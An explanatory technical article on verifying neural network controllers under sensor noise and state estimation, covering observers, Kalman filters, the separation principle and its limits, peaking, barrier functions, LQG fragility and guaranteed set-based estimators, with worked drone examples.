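# Sensor noise, state estimators and output-feedback verification of learned controllers

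## What does a deployed controller see, and what does a safety proof usually assume?

A neural network controller is a trained network that computes commands for a machine, such as the thrust of a drone's rotors or the steering angle of a car. The commands change the machine's motion, which changes the network's next input, so engineers study the network and the machine together as a closed loop. A formal proof about this loop can show, under stated assumptions, that none of the infinitely many trajectories from a given set of starting conditions ends in a collision, whereas testing covers only the trajectories that were run.

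Most safety proofs for learned controllers assume that the network reads the machine's true state, meaning all the quantities, such as position and velocity, that together with the inputs determine how the machine moves. A deployed network rarely has access to the true state. It receives sensor readings, which are noisy and usually incomplete, or an estimate that software computes from them. Output-feedback verification is the attempt to prove safety or stability for the control loop as deployed, including its sensors and any estimator.

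### The loop

Take a drone that holds its height indoors. Its vertical state x has two components, the height p and the vertical velocity s. Over a time step of length Δ they change as

p⁺ = p + Δ·s
s⁺ = s + Δ·(u + w)

Here u is the net acceleration that the rotors are commanded to produce, and w is the process disturbance, for instance a gust. A rangefinder on the underside measures height and nothing else, so the measurement is y = p + v, where v is measurement noise. The general form, for any machine, is

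x⁺ = f(x, u, w)
y = h(x) + v

with f describing the plant (the machine and its surroundings) and h the sensor. One turn of the loop runs as follows. The sensor produces y from the current state. An estimator combines y with its previous estimate and the last command to form a new estimate x̂. The network π computes u from x̂, the actuator applies u within its physical limits, and the plant moves to x⁺.

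A disturbance such as a gust pushes the drone directly, while sensor noise affects its motion only by changing the reading that the controller uses to choose a command. A proof can therefore account for disturbances and still leave out sensor noise. For example, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) requires its stability condition to hold under all admissible disturbances, but it considers controllers that use the state itself, not a noisy measurement of it.

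A controller cannot tell from a single height reading whether a drone is climbing or falling. It can estimate velocity from the difference between two successive readings, but if each reading can be off by 5 cm and they are taken 20 milliseconds apart, the estimate can be off by 5 metres per second.

### From readings to an estimate

A state estimator, or observer, does better by using a model of the machine. The classical design for a linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu with output y = Cx is the Luenberger observer:

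x̂⁺ = A x̂ + B u + L (y − C x̂)

The first two terms are a copy of the plant's model. The bracket is the innovation, the difference between the received and predicted measurements, and the gain L sets how strongly the innovation corrects each component of the state estimate. For the drone, L has two entries, one for height and one for velocity. When the measured height exceeds the predicted height, the observer raises both estimates, because a drone that is higher than predicted was probably climbing faster too.

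Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's, with disturbance and noise put back in, gives the behaviour of the estimation error e = x − x̂:

e⁺ = (A − LC) e + w − L v

Without disturbance or noise, the error decays to zero if every eigenvalue of A − LC has magnitude below one. If the system is observable, the designer can choose the gain L to place these eigenvalues freely. FBSwiki's *Output Feedback* defines a linear system as observable if its inputs and outputs over a stretch of time determine its state. The drone is observable because its velocity can be worked out from a series of height measurements. A large gain corrects old errors quickly, but it also feeds more of the sensor noise into the estimate through the last term.

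A state estimator is often slowest to converge on the component that no sensor measures. *Chapter 6 Output Feedback*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives the example of a pendulum with a measured angle and an unmeasured angular velocity, where the estimator's gain k corrects only the angle estimate. Raising k from 0.1 to 10 increases the guaranteed convergence rate from 0.0019 to 0.099, but the rate levels off at 0.1, even for k = 10,000. Because this gain doesn't correct the velocity estimate, the velocity error decays only as fast as friction damps the pendulum.

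A Kalman filter keeps the same predict-and-correct structure but computes its gain from a running covariance, a matrix that describes the expected size of the estimation errors and how errors in different components are correlated. Each prediction step adds uncertainty from the disturbance, and each measurement removes some. The gain is larger when the estimate is more uncertain relative to the sensor. For one directly measured quantity, an expected squared error of 4 and a noise variance of 1 give a gain of 4/(4 + 1), so the filter moves its estimate 80% of the way to the reading. Once the expected squared error has fallen to 0.25, it moves the estimate only 20% of the way. For a linear system with known Gaussian noise, no estimator has a smaller expected squared error. The extended Kalman filter applies the same formulas to a nonlinear system by linearising f and h around the current estimate,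 so its covariance is only approximate.

### What the network reads

Most safety proofs assume state feedback, u = π(x), in which the network receives the state itself. The network can instead receive the raw measurement, u = π(y). *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) analysed this second loop with a noisy linear sensor. This setup needs no estimator, but a network without memory has to act on a single reading, which for the drone does not include velocity.

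The third loop uses the estimate, u = π(x̂). Treating x̂ as if it were x is called certainty equivalence. For linear systems, the separation principle justifies designing the controller and observer separately, but it does not cover neural networks or nonlinear plants. Some designs also give the controller the current measurement. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) does this because different true states can share one estimate, and the measurement helps the network tell them apart. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) uses the same two inputs. With an observer in the loop, the state to track is the pair (x, e) instead of x alone, so the drone's state grows from two numbers to four.

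Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the verification literature has focused on controllers that observe the state exactly. For example, *Closing the Loop* (2026) and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) both define the controller as a network whose input is the full state.

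Safety proofs usually assume that the controller sees the true state, and the reasons are practical. Yang and colleagues attribute the assumption to solvers that could not handle the controller, dynamics, sensor, observer and certificate in one formula. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) says that designing output-feedback controllers directly is also distinctly more difficult, and starts from a state-feedback controller instead.

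### What the proofs establish

Reachability analysis checks whether the closed-loop system can enter a forbidden region within a fixed time. It starts from a set of possible initial states, computes the set of all states one step later, and repeats. Computing the exact reachable sets is infeasible for network controllers, so tools compute larger sets that contain them. If the larger sets miss the forbidden region, the exact ones do too. The method is therefore sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe system as safe under its stated assumptions. If a larger set touches the forbidden region, the result is inconclusive. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead works backwards from failure to compute the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the worst disturbance forces the system into failure within the time horizon, whatever the controller does.

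A Lyapunov function V proves that a system converges to a target. V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Yang and colleagues use the example of the plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u with the controller u = −x and V(x) = |x|², the squared distance from the origin. The next state is 0.9x, so each step multiplies V by 0.81. For harder systems, the condition holds only near the target. The proof then covers the states in the region under study with V(x) < ρ, where the level ρ is chosen so that each of these states is still in the region after one step. Because V falls, no trajectory can leave this set, so the whole set lies in the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop converges.

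A barrier function proves that the system never leaves a safe set, but not that it converges. The function b is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and its rate of change along the motion must satisfy ḃ ≥ −αb for some positive α, so b can decrease inside the set but not at the edge, where b = 0. A control barrier function only requires that some permitted input satisfy the inequality at each state. Software can then look for such an input while the machine runs and override the network when the network's command would violate the inequality.

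All these conditions reduce to inequalities that contain a neural network and must hold at every point of a region. A network verifier checks them by bounding the formula's output over a box of inputs, which consists of an interval for each input variable. The simplest method propagates intervals through the network layer by layer. It is fast, but its bounds are loose because it treats terms that depend on the same input as if they were independent. For example, for x − 0.5x with x between −1 and 1, it returns the range −1.5 to 1.5, while the true range is −0.5 to 0.5.

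Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared input and encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For example, when z ranges from −1 to 3, the ReLU output max(0, z) lies between the lines 0 and 0.75z + 0.75. Composing such lines backwards through the network gives one linear lower bound for the whole formula. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute.

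If that minimum is positive, the inequality holds on the whole box. If not, the bound may be too loose, so the verifier cuts the box in two and tries each half, where straight lines fit better, a method called branch-and-bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that processes tens of thousands of these sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. The tool also searches for counterexamples and can end with a proof, a violation or no answer within the time limit.

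Sensor noise and imperfect estimates fit naturally into this scheme because they often appear at the network's input, as Everett (2021) points out in *Neural Network Verification in Control*. They also make the boxes bigger. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for the drone's two state variables, and 10,000 when the two estimation errors are added.

### What the noise model lets a proof conclude

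A proof that includes the sensor needs an assumption about which errors can occur. One option is to bound them. Everett and colleagues assume that each noise term stays within known limits, and they assume nothing else about its distribution. The conclusion holds for every noise sequence within the limits, including one an adversary chooses, but the proof no longer applies if any noise term exceeds them.

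If a proof models sensor noise with a probability distribution, its safety guarantee is probabilistic. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no finite limit covers it completely. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) assumes Gaussian sensor noise and guarantees that, at each instant, the true state is outside the failure set with at least a chosen probability. It does not establish the same probability for a whole trajectory. If the permitted risk is 1% at each instant, adding the risks over 100 instants gives an upper bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing about the trajectory as a whole.

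The third option is an error bound measured on data. An engineer runs the estimator beside a more accurate reference, such as a motion-capture system, records the errors, and uses the largest or a high percentile as the bound. The proof then proceeds as for a bounded set, but it now relies on an empirical claim about future errors. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, note that the bound can always be made large enough to contain every error met in deployment, though this makes the analysis more conservative. The proof does not establish that the chosen bound is large enough. If future errors come from the same source as n recorded ones, the next error exceeds the largest of them with probability at most 1/(n + 1). This probability limit can fail if the lighting or the building changes.

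### From every state to every estimate

A true-state safety proof for a fixed controller shows that the trajectory under u = π(x) avoids failure for every starting state and every disturbance. An output-feedback proof must show the same for u = π(x̂), and also for every estimate x̂ the sensors allow. Lin and colleagues state their safety condition this way, over every error signal and every disturbance signal. Since the new condition only adds another "for every", existing tools can treat the estimation error as a further adversary. As long as a perfect estimate is among those allowed, the set of safe starting states can only shrink or stay the same, and any shrinkage is the amount by which the true-state proof overstated safety.

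If the controller in the Lyapunov example acts on an estimate x̂ that can be off by up to ε, the next state is 0.9x plus an error term of size at most 0.1ε. V is then certain to fall only while x is farther than ε from the target, so the state is guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of the target. If the error is constant, the system comes to rest at a distance from the target equal to the size of the error, even though x̂ is zero there.

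When the task is to choose a safe command rather than check a fixed controller, using an estimate also changes the order of the quantifiers. If the true state is available, the command can differ from state to state, but if only an estimate is available, a single command has to be safe for every state compatible with it. Lin and colleagues leave this case to future work because it alters the structure of the game between controller and disturbance. Suppose the drone is in a low corridor with an estimated vertical velocity of zero and a possible error of one metre per second either way. If it is falling, it needs more thrust to clear the floor, and if it is climbing, it needs less to clear the ceiling. Each of those states has a safe command, but there may be no command that is safe for both.

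## Why can a controller proved safe on the true state fail on an estimate?

For linear systems, the separation principle lets an engineer design a stabilising controller as if the state were known, design an observer separately, and connect the two to get a stable loop. The principle covers only stability and requires the estimation error to evolve independently of the controller, so it does not remove the need for output-feedback proofs.

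### The separation principle

Take the linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu with output y = Cx, the Luenberger observer from the previous section, and the linear controller u = −Kx̂. There is no disturbance or noise for now. Since x̂ = x − e, the command equals −Kx + Ke, and the loop becomes

x⁺ = (A − BK) x + BK e
e⁺ = (A − LC) e

As a single matrix acting on the pair (x, e), this has the blocks A − BK and BK in its upper row, and 0 and A − LC in its lower row. The characteristic polynomial of such a block-triangular matrix is the product of the polynomials of its diagonal blocks:

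det(λI − A + BK) · det(λI − A + LC)

The eigenvalues of the whole loop are therefore the controller's eigenvalues together with the observer's, so the loop is stable if K stabilises the plant on the true state and L makes the error decay. This result depends on the zero block, which is there because neither the state nor the command affects the error.

The University of Illinois's *ECE 486 Lecture 24* derives the same result in continuous time and states that it holds only for linear systems. It also gives the rule of thumb that output feedback performs essentially as well as full-state feedback if the observer is two to five times faster than the controller.

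The eigenvalues determine whether the state eventually returns to zero, but not how far it strays before then, how far persistent noise pushes it, or how the system behaves if the observer's model is slightly wrong.

### How much error a safe set tolerates

Sensor noise never dies out, so in a deployed loop the estimation error stays within some bound instead of decaying to zero. Whether the system remains safe then depends on the controller's gain. A plant with one state variable is enough to show this. Let x⁺ = 1.2x + u, so that without control the state moves 20% farther from zero at each step, and let the safe set be |x| ≤ 1. The controller is u = −kx̂ = −k(x − e), and the only assumption about the error is |e| ≤ ε. The next state is

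x⁺ = (1.2 − k) x + k e

Over the safe set, |x⁺| is largest when x is at an edge and the error has the sign that adds to the first term. The set is invariant, meaning that no trajectory leaves it, exactly when

|1.2 − k| + kε ≤ 1

A proof on the true state assumes ε = 0 and succeeds for every k from 0.2 to 2.2. Solving for ε gives the largest error the set tolerates, (1 − |1.2 − k|)/k.

| Gain k | Farthest next state if the true state is known | Room left before the edge | Largest tolerated error |
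|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With the true state, the gains 0.4 and 2.0 both bring a state at the edge to a distance of 0.8 from zero and converge at the same rate, but 0.4 tolerates five times as much estimation error. A gain of 0.25 leaves a quarter of the margin that 2.0 leaves, yet tolerates twice the error. The margin in a true-state proof is therefore a poor guide to how much estimation error a controller tolerates.

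If the gain is low, the controller barely counteracts the plant, so a small push is enough to take the state outside the safe set. A high gain can also fail because it multiplies the estimation error. With k = 2.0 and an error bound of 0.2, a state at x = 1 can land at −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2, which is outside the safe set. The loop is unsafe even though it is stable in the sense that the state stays bounded, with a magnitude of no more than 2 in the long run.

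In this one-dimensional version of the low-corridor problem, no other controller, including a neural network, tolerates more error than k = 1.2. If the first estimate is zero, the true state can be ε or −ε, so one command u has to satisfy both 1.2ε + u ≤ 1 and −1.2ε + u ≥ −1. This is possible only if ε is at most 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

In a neural controller, k corresponds to the network's local slope, which varies from state to state. A training objective that measures only how quickly the true state converges gives slopes of 0.4 and 2.0 the same score.

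### Large errors at the start

Even without noise, the estimation error can be large when the estimator starts, because its first estimate is a guess. *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control* (Khalil and Praly, 2013) gives an example in a linear loop that is stable by the separation principle. The plant is a double integrator, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and a command u that sets the acceleration. The controller is u = −2x₁ − 2x₂. The observer measures only position, and its eigenvalues are −1/τ and −2/τ, so a smaller τ makes it faster. The simulation starts at position 1 and at rest, with both estimates at zero.

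As τ shrinks, the trajectories do not approach those under state feedback, even though the observer at τ = 0.01 converges about 100 times faster than the controller, which the rule of thumb counts as more than fast enough. Solving the error equation shows that the gap of 1 between the measured and predicted positions drives the velocity estimate up to about 0.5/τ, which is 50 for τ = 0.01, and this drives the command to about −100. A faster observer makes the spike briefer but proportionally higher, so it still changes the true velocity by about −2. Under state feedback, the speed in this run never exceeds 0.65. A speed limit of 1 would therefore hold in the true-state proof but fail in the deployed loop, however fast the observer is.

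Control engineers call this spike peaking. In this example the designer could avoid it by setting the initial position estimate to the first measurement, but a later jump in the sensor reading would cause another spike. Khalil and Praly instead limit the command to between −4 and 4. A brief spike then has little effect, and the trajectories approach those under state feedback as τ shrinks.

### Safety checks that fire too late

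An estimation error can also make a safety check intervene too late. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 2²/(2·4) = 0.5 metres to stop. If the velocity estimate is 1.6 metres per second, the check computes a stopping distance of 0.32 metres and triggers braking only at that distance from the wall. The drone then hits the wall at √(2² − 2·4·0.32) = 1.2 metres per second, even if the estimate becomes exact as soon as braking starts.

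Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, argue that independently designed observers and controllers may be unsafe even without disturbances. They simulate a double integrator with no disturbance and no sensor noise, which has to keep its position below a limit. Their barrier function is

b(x) = −x₂ + α₀(x_max − x₁)

so the permitted velocity falls as the position approaches the limit. A standard safety filter enforces the barrier condition but reads the estimate as if it were the state. The observer's error decays exponentially, and the system still crosses the limit.

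A safety filter can fail on an estimate for two reasons. First, it uses b(x̂), but safety depends on b(x), which can be lower by as much as the estimation error times the steepest slope of b. Second, it predicts how b will change from the plant's equations, but the estimate follows the observer's equations, which include the correction from the innovation, so even b(x̂) may become negative. An estimation error that eventually vanishes does no lasting harm to stability, because the state can still converge afterwards, but safety fails if the state crosses the limit even once.

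Agrawal and Panagou also flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor on a figure-of-eight course with a physical barrier in its path, using an extended Kalman filter to estimate the state. With the standard safety filter, the quadrotor slowed down as it approached the barrier but still hit it. With a safety filter that allowed for estimation error, it stayed clear. The failure therefore occurs on hardware, but this comparison doesn't measure how often.

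### When the command changes the error

In both double-integrator simulations, the observer had an exact copy of the plant. Suppose instead that the actuator delivers m times the commanded input, while the observer assumes m = 1. The error equation becomes

e⁺ = (A − LC) e + (m − 1) B u

Because u depends on both x and e, the lower-left block of the loop's matrix is no longer zero. The state and the error now affect each other, so the eigenvalues of the two separate designs no longer determine whether the loop is stable.

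In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) proved that even a tiny mismatch between the plant and its model can destabilise a loop that relies on a state estimate. An LQG regulator combines a Kalman filter with the linear-quadratic regulator, the state-feedback law that minimises a quadratic cost on the state and the command. When this law acts on the true state in continuous time, the loop is guaranteed to remain stable if the plant's gain is wrong by up to a factor of two, or if a phase shift of up to 60 degrees enters the loop. Doyle showed that no such margins are guaranteed when the law acts on the Kalman filter's estimate.

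The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. It yields two conditions that are necessary for stability:

1 + (1 − m) d f > 0
d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1) d f > 0

where f is the size of the controller's gain and d that of the filter's. The first condition fails once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). If both gains are about 34, an actuator that is 0.09% too strong makes the loop unstable. Larger gains reduce the margin further, without any lower limit. The gains grow when the designer penalises control effort less or assumes stronger disturbances, and engineers had often used both adjustments in the hope of making a design less sensitive.

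Learning the controller from data doesn't remove the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, sampled Doyle's plant every 0.1 seconds and searched for a four-parameter policy that reads only the measurements, running gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy did 8.3% worse on the LQG objective than the optimal LQG controller and was almost as fragile. The closed loop was stable only for plant gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109 times the nominal value, compared with 0.9802 to 1.0007 for LQG, and its phase margin was 0.33 degrees, compared with 0.07. The search computed the expected objective exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, so sampling error cannot explain the fragility. Randomly perturbing the plant's input during training widened the margins but reduced performance somewhat.

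Fragile plants can also require far more training data. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on how much a learned controller's average cost exceeds the optimum. The bound holds for any learning algorithm once the dataset is large enough. The paper applies it to a variant of Doyle's example in which one parameter, r, sets both the sensor-noise variance and the penalty on control effort. As r goes to zero, the bound grows as r to the power −3/2. If r falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs about 1,000 times as much data to keep the bound the same. Giving the controller a history of measurements does not remove this need for more data.

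A safety or stability proof with m fixed at 1 would be correct for each of these loops but almost useless for a physical machine. The proof has to cover a range of plant gains with the observer in the loop, because the state-feedback controller's margins do not carry over to output feedback.

### Nonlinear plants and neural controllers

If a neural controller controls an exactly modelled linear plant, the equation for the estimation error e does not contain the controller, so the error decays as designed. The controller receives the estimate x − e, so the state follows x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x − e). If the controller stabilises the plant only from a limited region of attraction, early errors can push the state out of that region before they decay.

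In a nonlinear plant, the estimation error generally depends on the state and the command even if the observer's model is perfect, because the difference between f(x, u) and f(x̂, u) varies with x and u. The sensor can add to this dependence. A rangefinder fixed to a drone's underside measures along the drone's own axis, so at a tilt of 20 degrees over level ground it reads 6% too high. Because the controller's commands affect the tilt, an error bound based on flights with one controller may not hold for another that tilts the drone more.

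Even an estimation error that decays independently of the state can make a nonlinear loop diverge. Suppose that acting on the estimate changes the closed loop from ẋ = −x to ẋ = −x + x²e, and that the error follows ė = −e. With no error, the state decays to zero from every starting point. But from x = 2 and e = 1.5, the state reaches infinity in about 0.55 seconds, while the error is still decaying.

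Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, write that a general nonlinear counterpart to the separation principle remains elusive. They prove one under strong conditions. The state-feedback loop has to be contracting, which means that any two of its trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate, here c_K. The observer has to be contracting as well, at rate c_O, and its model has to match the plant exactly. The distance from the target x* then satisfies

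‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ ‖x(0) − x*‖ e^(−c_K t) + ℓ_u ℓ_K ‖e(0)‖ β(t)

β(t) = (e^(−c_O t) − e^(−c_K t)) / (c_K − c_O)

when the two rates differ. The constant ℓ_K is the controller's Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much its output changes per unit change in its input, and ℓ_u is the corresponding bound for the plant's response to the command. Both terms decay, so the loop is stable from every starting point.

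The second term starts at zero, rises and then falls, and its peak can be large enough to matter for safety. Suppose a plant starts exactly at its target, with c_K = 1, c_O = 5, ℓ_u = 1, ℓ_K = 10 and an initial error of 0.5. The bound allows the state to move up to 0.67 from the target before it returns. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 100, the bound allows 6.7. A user of the theorem would still have to check that the state stays inside the safe set during these excursions.

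*Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves a separation principle for one class of learned discrete-time models, provided the model is controllable and observable. It concludes that the closed loop is exponentially stable, but showing that the state stays within its constraints requires a separate argument.

### Recovering the state-feedback guarantee with a fast observer

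There is a class of nonlinear systems for which a true-state safety proof does carry over, with a computable correction. Lesser and Abate (2016), in *Safety Verification of Output Feedback Controllers for Nonlinear Systems*, consider plants that are feedback linearisable, which means that a suitable command can cancel the nonlinearity. In the form they use, the first state variable is the measured output, each further variable is the derivative of the one before, and the last obeys

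ẋₙ = b(x) + a(x) u

With the true state x, the command u = (−b(x) + Kx)/a(x) turns the plant into a linear system. Here b is part of the plant, not a barrier function. The deployed controller evaluates the same formula at the estimate x̂ and clips the result to the actuator's limits. The estimate comes from a high-gain observer, whose correction gains are α₁/τ, α₂/τ², …, αₙ/τⁿ, where τ is small.

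Lesser and Abate then bound the distance between the output-feedback trajectory x and the trajectory x̄ that state feedback would have produced from the same starting point. During the short initial period of length T₀, when the estimate may peak, they give

‖x − x̄‖ ≤ C₁ λ ln(k²/τ²ⁿ) τ

where C₁ bounds the plant's speed, k bounds the initial estimation error, n is the number of state variables and λ is a constant of the observer design. The plant has little time to move before the estimate settles, and the clipped command limits how fast it can go. From T₀ until the end of the time horizon T, the bound is

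‖x − x̄‖ ≤ [4 C₁ λ ln(k²/τ²ⁿ) E + M₂ γ ‖D‖ (E − 1)/(1 + M₁)] τ

with E = e^((1 + M₁)(T − T₀)). M₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the plant's nonlinear part, M₂ the largest value of a(x), and γ the Lipschitz constant of the controller. ‖D‖ comes from the scaling of the errors and equals 1 when τ is at most 1. Both bounds go to zero with τ.

The engineer removes a strip of width ξ, the larger of the two bounds, from the edge of the safe set and runs an ordinary state-feedback reachability analysis on what remains. Any starting state that passes is also safe under output feedback, because the real trajectory stays within ξ of the analysed one. The analysis uses n variables instead of the 2n needed to track the state and the estimate together.

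The numerical example is a double integrator with position limits of ±4, velocity limits of ±3 and commands between −1 and 1. For τ = 0.01, the peaking period lasts 0.06 seconds and ξ is 0.1768, which reduces the area of the permitted box by about 10%. For τ = 0.001, ξ falls to 0.022 and the reduction is only about 1%, so the true-state proof overstates safety by very little.

The example is favourable because its controller stabilises the plant. Lesser and Abate prove a tighter bound for that case and extend the guarantee to an infinite horizon. Without stability, the factor E grows exponentially with the horizon. For M₁ = 1 and a remaining time of five seconds, E is about 22,000, so τ must be extremely small for ξ to be useful.

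The theorem also assumes an exact model with one input and one output, functions a and b that are Lipschitz on the safe set, and an a(x) that stays above some positive value, so that the command always has an effect. The system must start in the interior of the safe set, and the first estimate must also lie in the set. The finite-horizon bound depends on the controller only through its Lipschitz constant and its clipped output, so in principle a neural network could replace the linearising formula. A network with a larger Lipschitz constant would require a larger ξ.

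The assumption that deployed systems are least likely to meet is that the measurement has no noise. A high-gain observer approximately differentiates the position signal, which amplifies the noise. Khalil and Praly show that with noise of size at most μ, the estimation error in their two-state example eventually satisfies

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ c₁τ + c₂μ/τ

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. The bound is smallest at τ = √(c₂μ/c₁), where it equals 2√(c₁c₂μ). If both constants are 1 and μ is 0.0001, the best choice is τ = 0.01, with an error bound of 0.02. Reducing τ to 0.001 would shrink the strip in the noise-free theory but raise this bound to 0.101. Better sensors help only slowly, since a sensor with 100 times less noise lowers the best achievable bound by a factor of 10.

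*Output Feedback Controllers Based on a Bank of High-Gain Observers* (2019) describes designs that start with a small τ for fast convergence, then switch to a larger one to reduce the noise. Lesser and Abate acknowledge that the estimate no longer converges to the true state when the output is disturbed, but they expect that it may still be possible to bound the distance between the trajectories. Such a bound would not shrink to zero with τ, so the safe set would lose a strip whose width depends on the sensor.

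## How large can the estimation error get?

In the one-dimensional example, the controller with gain k = 2 keeps the state within its limits only if the estimation error never exceeds 0.1. Its safety therefore depends on the sensor and the estimator. If the sensor noise has known limits, an engineer can compute a bound on the error that holds for every noise sequence within those limits. A Kalman filter instead gives a covariance, which describes the typical size of the error but does not bound it.

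### The error recursion and its invariant set

The error of a linear observer follows the recursion from the first section:

e⁺ = (A − LC) e + w − L v

Suppose the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u has the sensor y = x + v with |v| ≤ 0.1, and no process disturbance. The recursion becomes e⁺ = (1.2 − L) e − L v. The interval |e| ≤ ε is an invariant error set, meaning that an error inside it stays inside, if

|1.2 − L| ε + 0.1 L ≤ ε

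For gains L between 0.2 and 2.2, the smallest such ε is 0.1L/(1 − |1.2 − L|). The best choice is L = 1.2, which gives a hard bound of 0.12. With this gain, the new error is −1.2 times the latest noise and does not depend on the old error.

No estimator can guarantee an error below 0.12 here. Suppose every reading is exact. Two trajectories under the same commands move 20% farther apart at each step, so two states that are close now were even closer at every earlier reading. Every state within 0.1 of the latest reading is therefore consistent with all the readings, and one step later these states lie up to 0.12 from the middle one.

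The difference between 0.1 and 0.12 exists because the observer's estimate for the current step uses readings only up to the previous step. A controller that could act on the current reading would have an estimation error of at most 0.1, which is just small enough for k = 2.

With several state variables, a set E is invariant if (A − LC)E ⊕ W ⊕ (−L)V lies inside E. W and V contain the permitted disturbances and noises, and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each set. The smallest invariant set is the Minkowski sum of the possible effects of all past noise and disturbances.

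For the drone with a rangefinder, assume a reading every 20 milliseconds with an error of up to 5 cm, and gusts that accelerate the drone by up to 1 metre per second squared. The hard bound on the velocity error depends on where the designer places the observer's two eigenvalues:

| Both eigenvalues at | Velocity error from sensor noise (m/s) | From gusts (m/s) | Total (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 5.04 |
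| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With both eigenvalues at zero, the observer computes velocity from only the two latest readings, which gives the error of 5 metres per second mentioned in the first section. A slower observer averages over more readings but takes longer to respond to a gust.

### Tracking the set of possible states

An invariant error set has to cover the worst noise sequence that could ever occur. Set-membership estimation, also called guaranteed state estimation, uses the readings that actually arrived to compute a set that is certain to contain the true state. Althoff and Rath, in *Comparison of Guaranteed State Estimators for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, describe the basic cycle. From the previous set S, the estimator predicts

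S_p = A S ⊕ B u ⊕ W

Each new reading y is accurate to within σ, so the state must lie in the strip |Cx − y| ≤ σ. The estimator intersects S_p with this strip. If the software cannot store the resulting shape, the estimator encloses it in a slightly larger set that the software can store.

Suppose a drone's height is between 0.95 and 1.05 metres and its velocity is between −2 and 2 metres per second. After 0.1 seconds with no net acceleration, its height can be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25 metres. A reading of 1.2 metres, accurate to 5 cm, narrows this to between 1.15 and 1.25 metres. The drone must therefore have climbed at least 0.1 metres in 0.1 seconds, so its velocity is between 1 and 2 metres per second, even though no sensor measures velocity.

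Whether the software finds this range depends on how it stores sets. An interval box keeps a separate range for each variable, so it loses the link between height and velocity during the prediction, and the velocity range stays at −2 to 2. A tilted ellipsoid can preserve some of the link. But the sum or intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the estimator has to enclose the result in a larger ellipsoid at every step.

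A zonotope is the set of points c + Gξ, where every entry of the vector ξ ranges from −1 to 1. The drone's predicted set is exactly such a set:

p = 1 + 0.05ξ₁ + 0.2ξ₂
s = 2ξ₂

Linear maps and sums of zonotopes are zonotopes, but intersections generally are not. Althoff and Rath review a method that encloses the intersection in a zonotope with centre c + λ(y − Cc) and generators (I − λC)G and λσ. The designer can choose any vector λ, which plays the same role as an observer gain. For the drone, the narrowest velocity range this formula can give is 1 to 3 metres per second, twice as wide as the true range.

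A constrained zonotope adds linear equations on ξ. *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (2022) describes it as an affine transformation of a linearly constrained hypercube. The drone's reading becomes the equation 0.05ξ₁ + 0.2ξ₂ + 0.05ξ₃ = 0.2, where ξ₃ is the sensor noise, and the resulting velocity range is exactly 1 to 2. However, finding that range requires solving linear programs, and the description of the set grows with every reading unless the software simplifies it.

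Set-propagation estimators avoid intersections. They evaluate the observer's own equation on sets:

S⁺ = (A − LC) S ⊕ B u ⊕ L y ⊕ (−L)V ⊕ W

Althoff and Rath point out that the result can be ready before the next time step begins. An estimator that intersects sets can finish only after the new reading arrives, so a controller that needs a bound by the start of the step has to use an additional prediction.

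Althoff and Rath compared 18 estimators on a linear model of a car that changes lanes twice at 15 metres per second. The model has six state variables and a time step of 10 milliseconds. The car's sensors measure lateral acceleration, steering angle and lateral position, but not the side slip angle (the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel). The table gives the widths of the guaranteed intervals relative to the narrowest intervals any estimator achieved.

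| Set shape and method | Side slip angle | Yaw rate | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotope, intersection (CZN-B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| Zonotope, intersection (FRad-A) | 1.85 | 1.36 | 0.55 |
| Zonotope, propagation (FRad-C) | 2.02 | 32.4 | 0.47 |
| Ellipsoid, propagation (ESO-C) | 2.00 | 65.9 | 0.05 |
| Ellipsoid, intersection (ESO-A) | 3.21 | 293 | 1.1 |
| Zonotope, interval observer (Hinf-G) | 2.67 | 37.3 | 0.25 |

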